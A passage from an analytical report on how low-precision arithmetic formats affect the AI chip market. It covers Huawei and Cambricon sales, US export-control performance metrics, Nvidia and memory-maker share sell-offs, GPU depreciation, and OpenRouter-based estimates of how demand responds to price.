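The revenue figure suggests that the service can pay for itself. SemiAnalysis puts the full cost of a B200 at $1.95 an hour, so an Ascend 950DT would have to cost about nine times as much before its owner lost money at these prices. But DeepSeek chose the two hours, and it has published neither the chip's hourly cost nor the share of its total traffic that runs on Ascend. Without the hourly cost, the chip's cost per token can't be compared with that of Nvidia's chips.

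DeepSeek hasn't tied itself to Huawei. TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) reports that the company first published its inference software, DeepInfer, on 20 October with support for both vendors' chips. The December release also runs on Blackwell. DeepSeek's influence on chip design also extends beyond China. In 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026), the investor Kai-Fu Lee recalls that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited DeepSeek to consult its young engineers, who suggested changes to Nvidia's chips to relieve a data-transfer bottleneck. A person close to DeepSeek told the same outlet that working with Ascend and other Chinese chip makers was a company priority for 2026.

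### Cambricon's 2026 results

Cambricon's sales have grown fast since the share-price jump. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue rose 104% from a year earlier to 3.53 billion yuan ($530 million), and its net profit rose 148% to 1.40 billion yuan. Both were records, which Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026) attributes to the AI boom and strong Chinese demand for home-grown chips. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its latest quarter was about 200 times Cambricon's revenue.

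Cambricon's own explanation, in its *2026年第三季度报告* (2026), is that it kept expanding its market and helping customers put AI to use, with no mention of number formats. The report also records 123 million yuan of government subsidies in the first nine months, about 3% of net profit. This figure excludes regular subsidies tied to the ordinary business.

Cambricon's balance sheet gives mixed evidence on whether supply or demand limits its sales. Inventory rose 41% in three months to 11.7 billion yuan, more than three times the quarter's revenue. The notes Cambricon owes suppliers rose from 0.35 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 4.97 billion. The newspaper 中国证券报, in *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026), interprets these figures as a sign that the company is securing manufacturing capacity and building up stock for deliveries. That is plausible for a company with trouble getting chips made. But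 advance payments from customers fell from 188 million yuan to 141 million over the same three months, and inventory growing three times as fast as sales could also mean that some chips are waiting for buyers.

Investors have become less sure of Cambricon, whose shares had fallen 37.1% from their late-June high by 23 October, according to 郑 (2026), in *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元*. The company is targeting total revenue of at least 100 billion yuan for 2026 to 2028. If the fourth quarter matches the third, 2026 revenue will be about 13 billion yuan, leaving about 87 billion to earn over the following two years.

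Other Chinese chip makers are also growing. 沐曦股份 expected its nine-month revenue to rise by 106% to 151%, and Hygon's rose 58%. Causes that affect every Chinese vendor, such as export controls, could explain growth across the industry at least as well as a technical advantage at any one company.

### How US export rules count low-bit arithmetic

The United States restricts exports of AI chips to China using a measure that depends on number formats. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in charge of export controls, calls it total processing performance, or TPP. The definition, restated in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is

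TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-add steps per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 counts each multiply-add as two operations, as data sheets usually do. TPP is therefore the data-sheet speed times the number of bits. If the two inputs have different lengths, the longer one counts, so a chip that multiplies ternary weights by 8-bit activations would be rated at 8 bits.

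The first version of the rule, from October 2022, multiplied bits by trillions of operations per second. Exporters objected that the industry had no agreed definition of an operation, and BIS (2023) replaced the measure with TPP.

Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more need a licence for export to China, as do chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their TPP is high enough for their size. The A100 performs 624 trillion INT8 operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, just over the main limit. The table gives the TPP of newer chips, calculated from their speeds without sparsity. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100.

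| Chip | TPP in FP16 | TPP in FP8 | TPP in FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,824 | 15,832 | no native FP4 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| B300 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 54,000 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

On the H200 and B200, halving the number of bits doubles the speed, so the format doesn't affect the score. Nvidia's later chips gain more than that from low precision, and Rubin scores more than twice as high in FP4 as in FP16.

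In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licences for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. This covers the H200 and AMD's MI325X but not the B200. The US government takes a 25% fee on the sales, according to JD Supra.

The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and extends the controls to remote access. Exporters now need a licence for chips they know will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China, wherever the data centre is. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists no change to the TPP formula among the rule's main provisions. The limit equals about 758 H200s, 333 B200s or 86 Rubin GPUs under that formula.

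Counting by bits gives a 4-bit operation half the weight of an 8-bit one. For AI, the two are increasingly close in value, because models lose little quality when they go from 8 bits to 4. A chip just under the limit of 21,000 can do about 1,300 trillion operations per second in FP16, 2,600 trillion in FP8 or 5,200 trillion in FP4. As developers learn to use fewer bits, a chip under the same legal limit can do more useful work.

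A vendor could exploit this by designing a chip for China with fast FP4 circuits and a TPP under the limit. The January rule makes that difficult because it applies only to chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, and it caps shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers.

### Why Chinese chips are selling

Export controls are the most obvious explanation. The US government put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019 and has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter assumes no sales of data-centre computing chips to China. Few buyers with a free choice would pick a 950PR over a B200, which is more than four times as fast in the same format, unless the 950PR's price was very low. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports that Chinese chip production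 sped up alongside the controls. This is a correlation, but there is a clear mechanism by which the controls could have caused the increase.

The controls can't be the full explanation since January, because the H200 has been available under licence and has about twice the 950PR's TPP. Chinese policy may explain the rest. When BIS announced the change, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had said China was rejecting the H200. But American licence conditions could also explain the missing sales. An exporter has to arrange independent testing and prove that American customers won't have to wait, and BIS can still refuse the licence.

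Purchasing records are consistent with the state playing a role, but they don't prove it. According to China AI Dispatch's *The Co-Design*, China Mobile, a state-owned company, specified 776 Ascend nodes in its procurement for 2026 and 2027. The same newsletter cites a Reuters report that ByteDance had booked half of the Ascend 950's production and that Alibaba and Tencent had also placed large orders. These three companies are private, and the size of their orders doesn't show whether they wanted the chips, followed official guidance or had nothing better to buy.

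Limited supply restricts what these sales figures can show. Fortune (2026) reported in April that DeepSeek expected to cut V4 Pro's price later in the year, once Huawei was making more Ascend 950s. If Huawei sells every chip it can produce, its sales reflect production capacity, and a better number format can't increase the number sold. It can only raise the price or change who gets the chips. The export controls also contribute to the shortage. A 950PR has a TPP of 8,000, well above the limit of 4,800, so a foreign manufacturer that relies on American technology would need a licence to supply such a chip to China.

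Number formats probably matter more for what Chinese customers can do with the chips they have. Faster arithmetic and smaller weights are more useful to a country that can't buy enough chips than to one that can. Huawei's work on HiFloat4, which came close to NVFP4 in training tests, is consistent with a motive to get more out of scarce chips. In that sense low precision has helped Nvidia's rivals, but in a market that politics had already largely closed to Nvidia.

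If trade reopened, the formats could make it harder for Nvidia to return to China, since Chinese developers would have models and software that run well on Chinese chips. But the formats would not prevent Nvidia's return, because V4 uses the open MX format and DeepSeek's code supports Blackwell.

Sales outside China would be a better test, because buyers there can choose between Huawei and Nvidia. TechNode reported on 1 December that Huawei's cloud business was taking its Ascend 950 computing service to overseas markets. If customers there choose it over Nvidia's GPUs at a similar cost per token, export controls and Chinese purchasing policy can't be the main reason for their choice.

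## Share prices and analysts' forecasts

Since the start of 2025, investors have twice sold chip shares on news that AI models could need less computing or memory. Chip makers' sales kept growing after both sell-offs. Share prices show what investors worried about and when, but not whether low precision hurts GPU vendors. Analysts' forecasts are easier to check against events, and both pessimistic and optimistic forecasts about Nvidia have been partly wrong.

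### DeepSeek and the fall in Nvidia's shares

Nvidia's shares closed at $142.62 on Friday 24 January 2025 and at $118.51 the following Monday, a fall of 17%. California Insider's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History* puts the lost market value at $593.7 billion, a one-day record for any company on Wall Street. Fortune (2025) reported falls of more than 19% at Broadcom and more than 15% at TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips. Dell, Oracle and Super Micro Computer, which build or run data centres that use Nvidia GPUs, each fell by at least 8.7%, according to NBC DFW.

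DeepSeek's R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, triggered the fall in Nvidia's market value. Willison (2025), in *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia*, noted that R1's quality was similar to that of OpenAI's o1 at about a twenty-seventh of the price. This made investors question whether leading AI models needed as many Nvidia chips as investors had assumed. Nvidia responded by praising R1 as an example of "Test Time Scaling", which means using more computing for each answer, so it was pointing out that models like R1 still need a lot of chips (*Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns*, 2025).

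Low precision was relevant because DeepSeek had trained V3, the model underneath R1, mostly in FP8. Jeffrey Emanuel, who has worked in computer science and investment analysis, emphasised this in his essay *The Short Case for Nvidia Stock*, which Willison summarises. Emanuel argued that training in FP8 from the start saves memory without hurting quality, so a developer needs "far fewer GPUs overall".

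However, FP8 can explain only a small part of the fall. DeepSeek had published V3 and its training method in December 2024, a month before Nvidia's shares fell. Going from 16 bits to 8 also roughly doubles the speed of the arithmetic at best, while Willison's summary puts V3 at about 45 times the training efficiency of its competitors. If that figure is right, more than a 22-fold gain came from elsewhere. FP8 also posed little outside threat to Nvidia, which had sold GPUs with FP8 circuits since 2022. DeepSeek trained V3 on one of them, the H800, a version of the H100 made for China.

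Nvidia's revenue kept growing after the fall. It was $47 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2025, up 56% from a year earlier, and by September the company's market value had passed $4 trillion, according to Trefis' *Bitcoin Escaped GPU Cost, Is AI Next?*. Its market value had been about $3.5 trillion before the fall.

### TurboQuant and the memory makers

In late March 2026 Google publicised TurboQuant, a method for compressing the key-value cache to about 3 bits per number. It rotates each list of numbers at random to spread out the outliers, then rounds the results. The idea resembles the Hadamard rotations that developers use in 4-bit training. TurboQuant needs no retraining, so an operator could apply it to an existing model.

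Google said the method cuts the memory needed to run large language models by at least a factor of six. *Google breakthrough spurs chip selloff despite analyst doubt* (Schussler) reported that shares in SK Hynix, a leading maker of HBM, fell by as much as 6.4% and that shares in the flash-memory maker Kioxia fell by 6.4%. On 26 March Micron was down 5% at $364 and Sandisk was down 8% at $623 (Moadel, 2026, *Sandisk Falls 8%, Micron Drops 5%*).

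Other news was pushing the same shares down. AllMind's *Why Micron Stock Is Falling Today* links an earlier 3.9% drop in Micron to Wells Fargo's warning, in a note on TurboQuant, that compression could reduce demand for Micron's HBM, and to a report that SK Hynix was preparing to list in the United States. A listing would give investors another memory maker to buy. Sandisk had just committed $1 billion to a stake in another memory company. Kioxia's shares had risen 700% since the end of August, so some holders probably wanted to take profits.

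Most of the analysts quoted that week thought the selling was a mistake, though for different reasons:

- Morgan Stanley's Shawn Kim called TurboQuant good for hyperscalers, because it would let them run models eight times as fast with a sixth of the memory.
- JPMorgan's trading desk saw no near-term threat to memory consumption and expected investors to take profits.
- Andrew Jackson of Ortus Advisors expected little effect on demand because memory was so scarce.
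- Ben Barringer of the wealth manager Quilter Cheviot considered the technology evolutionary and saw no change in long-term demand, as Webull reported.
- Bank of America's analyst Arya expected developers to spend a sixfold saving on longer contexts or better accuracy instead of buying less memory. He pointed out that Google itself had raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to about $180 billion, when analysts had expected about $127 billion.

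Kim's "6x less memory" is too high if it refers to the whole system, because TurboQuant compresses the cache but not the model's weights. Compressing the cache sixfold cuts total memory use by 74% if the cache is eight times the size of the weights, and by 42% if the two are the same size. For an operator who already stores the cache in 8 bits, going to 3 bits shrinks it only by a factor of 2.7.

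Memory shares soon recovered. Sherwood News' *Memory stocks bounce as Bernstein analyst calls TurboQuant fears “overdone”* quotes Bernstein's Mark Newman, who expected TurboQuant to have a negligible effect on flash memory and none on hard disks, whose makers' shares had also fallen. Memory shares rallied again on a Monday, and Kawa found hardly any news to explain the rise (*Memory stocks forget TurboQuant and remember how to rally*).

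By July Micron was trading at $933, about 2.6 times its price on 26 March, even after a 5% drop that morning. Seal reports in *Memory, Data Storage Stocks Slide in Tech Selloff* that Samsung had just announced a 19-fold increase in profit. This is strong evidence that memory demand did not collapse in the months after TurboQuant, but weaker evidence about the technology itself, because memory was in short supply. When buyers want more than factories can make, a method that halves each buyer's needs may only reduce the number of unfilled orders. A proper test of the Wells Fargo concern would come when supply catches up.

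### What a one-day fall can show

A share price is roughly investors' estimate of a company's future profits, marked down for delay and risk. Very different beliefs can lower that estimate by the same amount. When Nvidia's shares fell 17% in January 2025, investors could have expected its profits to be 17% lower in every future year than they had previously forecast. They could also have seen a 34% chance that profits would be half their forecast and a 66% chance of no change. In the second case, Nvidia's later growth wouldn't show that they had been wrong to sell, because they had already thought growth was the more likely outcome.

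Economists often use an event study to measure the effect of news on a share. They subtract the return that the share would normally have had, given what the market did that day:

abnormal return = actual return − (β × market return),

where β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market. The Nasdaq fell by about 3% on 27 January 2025. If Nvidia's β were 1.5 (an illustrative value), 4.5 points of its fall would be normal and about 12.4 points abnormal. But DeepSeek was also the main reason the Nasdaq fell, so the subtraction removes some of the effect it is supposed to measure. The remaining 12.4 points would cover everything investors learned about DeepSeek, including its prices, its open weights and its Chinese origin. No event study could give FP8 a separate share of the fall, because investors learned all of this together.

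Broadcom's shares fell at least as far as Nvidia's. Broadcom helps Google make TPUs, so its shares should have done better than Nvidia's if investors had expected low precision to move work from GPUs to custom chips. The simplest explanation is that investors feared lower spending on AI hardware of every kind.

The TurboQuant sell-off looks indiscriminate. The key-value cache normally sits in HBM, so HBM makers had the most to lose. But shares in flash and hard-disk makers fell too, and in the figures for 26 March Sandisk, a flash company, did worse than Micron, which makes HBM.

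Micron's fall was also small by its own standards. Its shares dropped 13% on one day in June, after the company had gained $1 trillion in value that year, according to Morningstar's *Micron and Sandisk lead a sharp tech selloff*. The July drop followed excellent results from Samsung. Since a share can lose 5% on good news about its industry, a 5% loss in the week of a Google announcement is weak evidence of the announcement's effect.

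### The case against Nvidia's designs, and the replies

Emanuel's essay is the broadest version of the argument that Nvidia's position depends on GPU designs that customers may stop needing. He listed four things that protect the company and thought all of them were under threat: reliable Linux drivers, the CUDA programming software, fast links between GPUs, and margins high enough to pay for more research than rivals can afford.

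On software, he pointed to tools such as JAX and Triton, which let developers write code that runs on several kinds of chip, and expected language models to help move the remaining code to other chips. AMD's later hundredfold speedup on DeepSeek V4 Pro within a month gives him some support. It suggests that CUDA gives Nvidia a head start on each new model but doesn't shut rivals out.

Emanuel's argument about links between chips has held up less well. He expected companies such as Cerebras, whose chips are the size of a whole wafer, to make the links less important. Instead, the links have become one of Nvidia's main strengths, and even Amazon plans to support them.

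The essay's most persuasive argument is about Nvidia's margins, which Emanuel put at 75 to 90% on some products. Margins that high give Nvidia's biggest customers a strong reason to design their own chips, and all of them were doing so. Hyperscalers use enough chips to overcome the usual objection that a custom chip pays off only at very high volume. This argument would hold even if everyone still calculated in 16 bits, because the main saving comes from avoiding Nvidia's margin.

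The semiconductor analysis firm TechInsights said in its *Market Readiness Index* that BitNet, Microsoft's family of ternary models, could cut memory needs and delays by up to 16 times and end the boom in AI shares. It gave BitNet a readiness score of 6 and said the models needed more validation before production use.

The 16-fold figure depends on an old baseline of 32-bit weights. Chips usually store a ternary weight in 2 bits, because packing weights closer to the theoretical 1.58 bits takes extra work. The saving is eightfold over the 16-bit weights that developers normally start from, and about twofold over the 4-bit weights that Kimi and DeepSeek already use. The key-value cache doesn't shrink unless the developer compresses it separately. Halving the size of the weights again would still matter to a memory maker, but much less than the 16-fold figure implies, and customers would have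 to accept the loss of quality that ternary models have shown so far.

In September 2025 Trefis, an investment research firm, warned that inference could move from GPUs to custom chips, as Bitcoin mining had. Miners switched from ordinary processors to GPUs, and within a few years to chips that did only Bitcoin's calculation, far more efficiently. Trefis suggested that inference could follow because running a finished model is repetitive, predictable and sensitive to cost. It cited a $10 billion order for custom chips that Broadcom had just disclosed, which press reports attributed to OpenAI. Broadcom later named the buyer as Anthropic, which was ordering Google's TPUs. This makes the example worse for Nvidia, because Anthropic had no chip of its own to promote and still chose a competitor's product.

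The analogy with Bitcoin mining fails because the calculations used in AI change more often. Bitcoin's rules fix the function that miners compute, so a mining chip becomes obsolete only when a better mining chip appears. AI developers have gone from 16-bit formats to FP8, INT4 weights and NVFP4 within a few years. Trefis acknowledged that changes in models could make custom chips obsolete. TPUs avoid much of this risk because they are programmable and run several formats, but that flexibility also keeps their advantage over GPUs smaller than the one Bitcoin chips had.

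SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia resets the economics of AI factories, again* (2026) argues that Nvidia is in the position Intel held in the PC era, selling the most chips, so that its costs fall fastest and rivals wear themselves out trying to keep up. The article said that TPUs had "reached a ceiling" because they can't match Nvidia's volume or networking, and warned Google that relying on them might slow the development of its Gemini models.

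One weakness in the argument about volume is that TSMC manufactures both Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, so much of what it learns from making one helps it make the other. Nvidia still benefits from scale in chip design, software and supply contracts, but a buyer as large as Google can spread its own design costs over millions of chips.

### How long a GPU keeps its value

Nvidia's customers spread the price of a GPU over the years they expect to use it, which accountants call depreciation. If a new number format makes old GPUs uncompetitive sooner than expected, these customers have been overstating their profits and may have less money for new chips.

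In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued on X that Nvidia's chips have a product cycle of two to three years while hyperscalers write them off over much longer periods. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. At the start of 2025 Amazon had cut the accounting life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta had lengthened its own to five and a half. Nvidia replied to Burry that customers depreciate GPUs over four to six years because they last that long, and that A100s from 2020 were still heavily used.

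Suppose a cloud company buys $12 billion of GPUs and for six years earns $4 billion a year from them before depreciation.

| | Four-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation per year, years 1 to 4 | $3 billion | $2 billion |
| Profit per year, years 1 to 4 | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Profit per year, years 5 and 6 | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| Total profit over six years | $12 billion | $12 billion |
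| Value still on the books after year 4 | none | $4 billion |

The cash is the same in both columns. Assuming a six-year life doubles the early profits and lowers the later ones by the same total amount. If the GPUs stop earning after four years, the company that assumed six has to write off $4 billion at once, which reduces its total profit to $4 billion, the same as that of the company that assumed a shorter life.

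Fast growth widens the gap. If the company buys $12 billion of GPUs in the first year, $24 billion in the second and $48 billion in the third, its depreciation in the third year is $21 billion with a four-year life and $14 billion with a six-year life. Growing companies can therefore look much more profitable than they are while they keep growing, which was the basis of Burry's complaint.

FP4 matters here because it can change how much an old GPU earns. In the Kimi test, an H200 rented at $1.24 an hour would match a new B200 if both ran INT4, but the H200's price would have to fall to $0.48 if the B200 ran NVFP4. After paying for electricity and space, the H200's owner would then keep $0.20 an hour instead of $0.96, or about $1,750 a year instead of $8,400.

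That would be a good reason to use a short accounting life, but it assumes that any customer who wants a B200 can rent one at cost. During a shortage, old chips rent for whatever customers who can't get new ones will pay. CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, reported in November 2025 that it had quickly rebooked a batch of H100s at about 95% of the original price when the first contract ended. CoreWeave has an interest in reporting this, and one batch is a small sample, but this kind of evidence could settle the question. If rents for H100s and H200s fall quickly once FP4 chips are plentiful, Burry will be right about those chips.

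Some observers expected number formats to have the opposite effect. *INT4 vs FP4* (2025), an article on Hugging Face, argued that Moonshot's choice of INT4 for Kimi K2 Thinking had made H100s valuable for at least another two years. Blackwell has no fast circuits for 4-bit integers, and converting the weights to FP4 loses accuracy, so owners of older chips had less reason to replace them. The article added that this would help big technology companies justify depreciating their chips over many years.

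The Kimi cost figures support only part of this. Buyers who insisted on Moonshot's INT4 format had little reason to upgrade from the H200. But Nvidia soon released NVFP4 versions of the Kimi models, which gave customers willing to accept the conversion a reason to replace older chips.

The article also called FP4 "objectively superior", which readers disputed in the comments. One reader had tested INT4 with the same fine scale factors as NVFP4 on Qwen3 4B, a small open model. The INT4 version's predictions stayed closer to the original model's, while NVFP4 did slightly better on two benchmarks. Chen and Wu found a similar near-tie on a larger set of models.

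Nvidia sells more replacement GPUs when each one has a shorter useful life. A customer that keeps 1.2 million GPUs running has to buy 300,000 a year if each lasts four years, 50% more than the 200,000 it would need if each lasted six. But a shorter life also raises the cost of every token the customer sells, and a customer that can't earn back the price of its chips in time will eventually buy fewer.

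### How the forecasts compare with results

Most of the forecasts included no numbers or deadline, so their accuracy is hard to judge. The table compares them with the closest available results.

| Forecast | Results by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Emanuel, January 2025: FP8 training means far fewer GPUs | Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $47 billion in mid-2025 to $115.8 billion |
| Emanuel: rivals and customers' own chips threaten Nvidia's margins | Gross margin rose from 73.4% to 74.8% in a year, with 71 to 72% forecast for the next quarter |
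| Trefis, September 2025: inference may move to custom chips | TPU sales grew fast and outside buyers signed up, but Nvidia still led in inference |
| *INT4 vs FP4*, November 2025: H100s stay valuable for two more years | Not due until November 2027 |
| SiliconANGLE, January 2026: TPUs have reached a ceiling | Broadcom shipped an estimated 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, double its earlier rate |
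| SiliconANGLE: Rubin needs a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell to train a very large model | 1.94 times as fast per GPU in the MLPerf test on DeepSeek-V3 |
| Wells Fargo, March 2026: TurboQuant could reduce demand for HBM | Micron's shares were 2.6 times as high by July |
| TechInsights: BitNet could cut memory needs up to 16-fold | No evidence of large ternary models in data centres |

Forecasts of falling demand were the least accurate. Forecasts that customers would build or buy alternatives to GPUs were more accurate, and SiliconANGLE's claim about a ceiling looks wrong. These results are compatible because a fast-growing market has room for more TPUs and more GPUs.

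Margins are the best way to detect the competition that Emanuel expected, because a company under pressure usually has to cut its prices. Nvidia's gross margin was 75.0% in the quarter to July 2026 and 74.8% in the next, so there was no sign of price cuts by October. The forecast drop of about three percentage points may be the start of price cuts, but it may also come from the costs of introducing Rubin or from expensive memory. One quarter's forecast isn't enough to tell which.

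The Rubin comparison isn't quite like for like, because SiliconANGLE was repeating Nvidia's projection for a next-generation model much larger than DeepSeek-V3. The gain may well be greater for that model.

### The autumn of 2026

Nvidia's shares reached a record in October 2026. By 20 November they had lost $2.6 trillion in value in seven weeks, more than four times their loss over DeepSeek, according to *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026). If investors had come to believe that low precision was undermining the company, that belief should appear in explanations of this fall.

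It doesn't. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) covers 5 November, when Nvidia fell 9% and AMD 15% during trading. Reuters names several causes, none of them technical:

- The Democrats' midterm victory had raised the prospect of pauses in data-centre construction. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that such pauses could put about 30% of the American capacity planned for 2028 at risk.
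- Higher interest rates had made it harder for smaller cloud companies to borrow. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record.
- Investors doubted that the money going into AI would earn a sufficient return. One fund manager described a market moving "from the promise of AI to the price of AI".

Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, also linked the fall to voters' rejection of data centres two days earlier.

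The later falls had more to do with Nvidia itself. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in mid-November, though the shares had already dropped from their record, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Fell Before Huang’s Exit as Board Names Kress Interim CEO* (2026). The shares fell 14% on 20 November after Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, was examining Nvidia's accounting. Press reports linked the inquiry to Nvidia's decision to stop reporting sales by billing address, after sales booked through Singapore had risen 70% to $104 billion.

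By 4 December Huang was back in charge, and the shares lost another 7.8%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) cites the expected delay to Nvidia's quarterly filing and senators' questioning of Huang about chips that had ended up in China. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, roughly unchanged from two months earlier and nearly 20% below target.

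Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reports that Nvidia and Broadcom were both down 8.1% shortly before the close, and AMD was down 7.8%. The filing and the Senate hearing concerned only Nvidia, so the nearly equal falls suggest that worries about AI spending mattered more that day. As in January 2025, share prices gave no sign that investors expected custom chips to gain what GPUs would lose.

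*Chip Stocks Bleed as Nvidia Crisis Drags Nasdaq Lower* (International Business Times, 2026) lists four causes of the fall in chip stocks: weaker forecasts for spending on AI accelerators, the leadership crisis, legal claims against memory makers and high bond yields. Low-precision arithmetic could in principle have contributed to the weaker forecasts by reducing the computing that models need, but other reporters attributed them to financing and construction delays.

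Nvidia was trading at $139.08 on the afternoon of 4 December, according to *Nasdaq 100 falls 2.2% as Nvidia drops 7.6% on AI profit doubts* (Ivanov, 2026). That was slightly below its price on the last trading day before the DeepSeek fall, although quarterly earnings per share had risen from $1.30 to $2.70 in the past year alone. The price was only about 13 times the company's latest quarterly earnings, annualised. Investors evidently doubted that earnings would stay this high, and reporters attributed their doubts to politics, debt, accounting and OpenAI's sales.

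## Studies of how demand responds to cheaper computing

Cheaper arithmetic reduces spending on chips only if people don't use enough extra computing to offset the lower price. Economists have begun to measure how demand for AI responds to price, mostly with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets developers reach hundreds of models through one interface. Some of their estimates imply that a price cut raises spending, and others imply that it lowers spending. Nearly all of them measure the response to one model's or one seller's price, which is larger than the response of the whole market.

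### The Jevons paradox

In the 1860s the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain's coal consumption had risen as steam engines became more efficient. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, describe how efficiency reduces the coal needed for each unit of output but also makes output cheaper, which attracts more buyers.

Price elasticity determines which effect is larger. The table applies the spending formula, k^(ε−1), to price cuts of 1.6-fold, 2-fold and 3.3-fold. Tests of native 4-bit arithmetic found savings of 1.6-fold to 3.3-fold.

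| Elasticity | Spending after a 1.6-fold price cut | After a halving | After a 3.3-fold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| 1.2 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.27 |
| 1.9 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.93 |

The same factors apply to the number of hours that chips run, which matters more to a GPU vendor. Suppose a new format halves both the chip time and the price per token. At an elasticity of 1.2, customers use 2.3 times as many tokens, each of which takes half as long, so chips run 15% more hours.

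This assumes that sellers pass on the whole saving. If chip time halves but the seller cuts its price by only a quarter, use grows 1.41-fold at the same elasticity and chip hours fall by 29%. Chip hours would rise only if the elasticity were above 2.4. If a seller keeps much of the saving as profit, demand for GPUs can therefore fall even when customers are quite sensitive to price.

### Estimates from token sales

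The effect of price on use is hard to measure because better models cost more and also attract more users. A simple comparison therefore makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using open-source models, which several companies sell at different prices. The paper studies the wider market with data from OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure, but its price elasticities come only from OpenRouter data, about 32,500 daily records.

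Comparing all models on the same day gave an elasticity of 0.55. Allowing for differences in quality between models raised it to 1.08. The strictest version compared companies selling the same model on the same day, allowed for lasting differences between them, and gave 1.11. At that elasticity, a company that cut its price by 1% sold about 1.11% more tokens.

The standard error of the last estimate is 0.22, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.68 to 1.54, so the data don't show that the elasticity is above 1. Some of the response to price comes from OpenRouter's software, which picks the seller for many requests partly on price. Demirer and colleagues conclude that Jevons effects are unlikely in the short run, because the elasticity of the whole market must be smaller than that of one seller.

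A New York University thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), found a similar range using 27 weeks of data to February 2026 on 53 models. Individual models' prices rarely changed, so Lisk grouped each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value products, whose average prices moved more. Some of that movement comes from customers switching to a cheaper model within a group, with no change in any listed price.

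Lisk's elasticity depends on how large he assumes the whole market is, including people who use AI elsewhere or not at all. If it is twice the size of OpenRouter's, the elasticity is 0.78, and a price cut lowers spending on a product. If it is 1.5 times the size, the elasticity is 1.10, and a price cut raises spending. The right multiple is unknown. His finding about competition is more robust. A price change at one product shifted about 15 times as much demand to or from rivals in its own group, open or proprietary, as to or from products in the other group.

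Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed 261 model versions on OpenRouter from February 2024 to May 2026. They estimate a price elasticity of demand of about 0.7 for a typical version, or 0.36 when they use only changes in a version's own price. They tried to use DeepSeek's January 2025 release of cheap models as a natural experiment, but rivals' prices hardly moved. The same method gave similar results for any eight-week period they chose, so it was measuring only lasting differences between cheap and expensive models. If expensive versions have advantages that benchmarks miss, the true elasticity is higher than 0.7.

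Zhang and colleagues found that a version's quality affects its share of use much more than its price does. An improvement of one standard deviation in benchmark ability multiplied a version's share by about 15, while they estimate that halving the price would multiply it by only about 1.6. A loss of less than a fifth of a standard deviation in ability would cancel the gain from halving the price. If a smaller number format modestly lowers quality, a developer could therefore lose as many customers as the cheaper tokens attract.

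*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also describes demand as inelastic overall. Businesses with critical tasks keep paying high prices, while hobbyists and people running automated pipelines switch to cheap models. Use of some efficient models rose sharply as their prices fell, because customers gave them longer texts and ran them more times.

### New demand and switching

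One seller's price elasticity is larger than the market's because a seller that cuts its price alone also takes customers from rivals. Suppose a seller cuts its price by 10% and its sales rise from 100 tokens to 111, with nine of the extra tokens coming from rivals and two from new demand. That seller's elasticity is about 1.1. If every seller cut its price by 10%, customers would have no reason to switch and each seller would gain only the two tokens of new demand, so the market's elasticity is about 0.2.

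Low precision is closer to the second case, because any company can use it. A rough calculation from Lisk's estimated model implies that a 1% price cut on every OpenRouter product would raise total use by only about 0.1%. That figure is not a measurement, because total use can't respond to price in his data. He sets the size of the market at twice OpenRouter's usage in every week.

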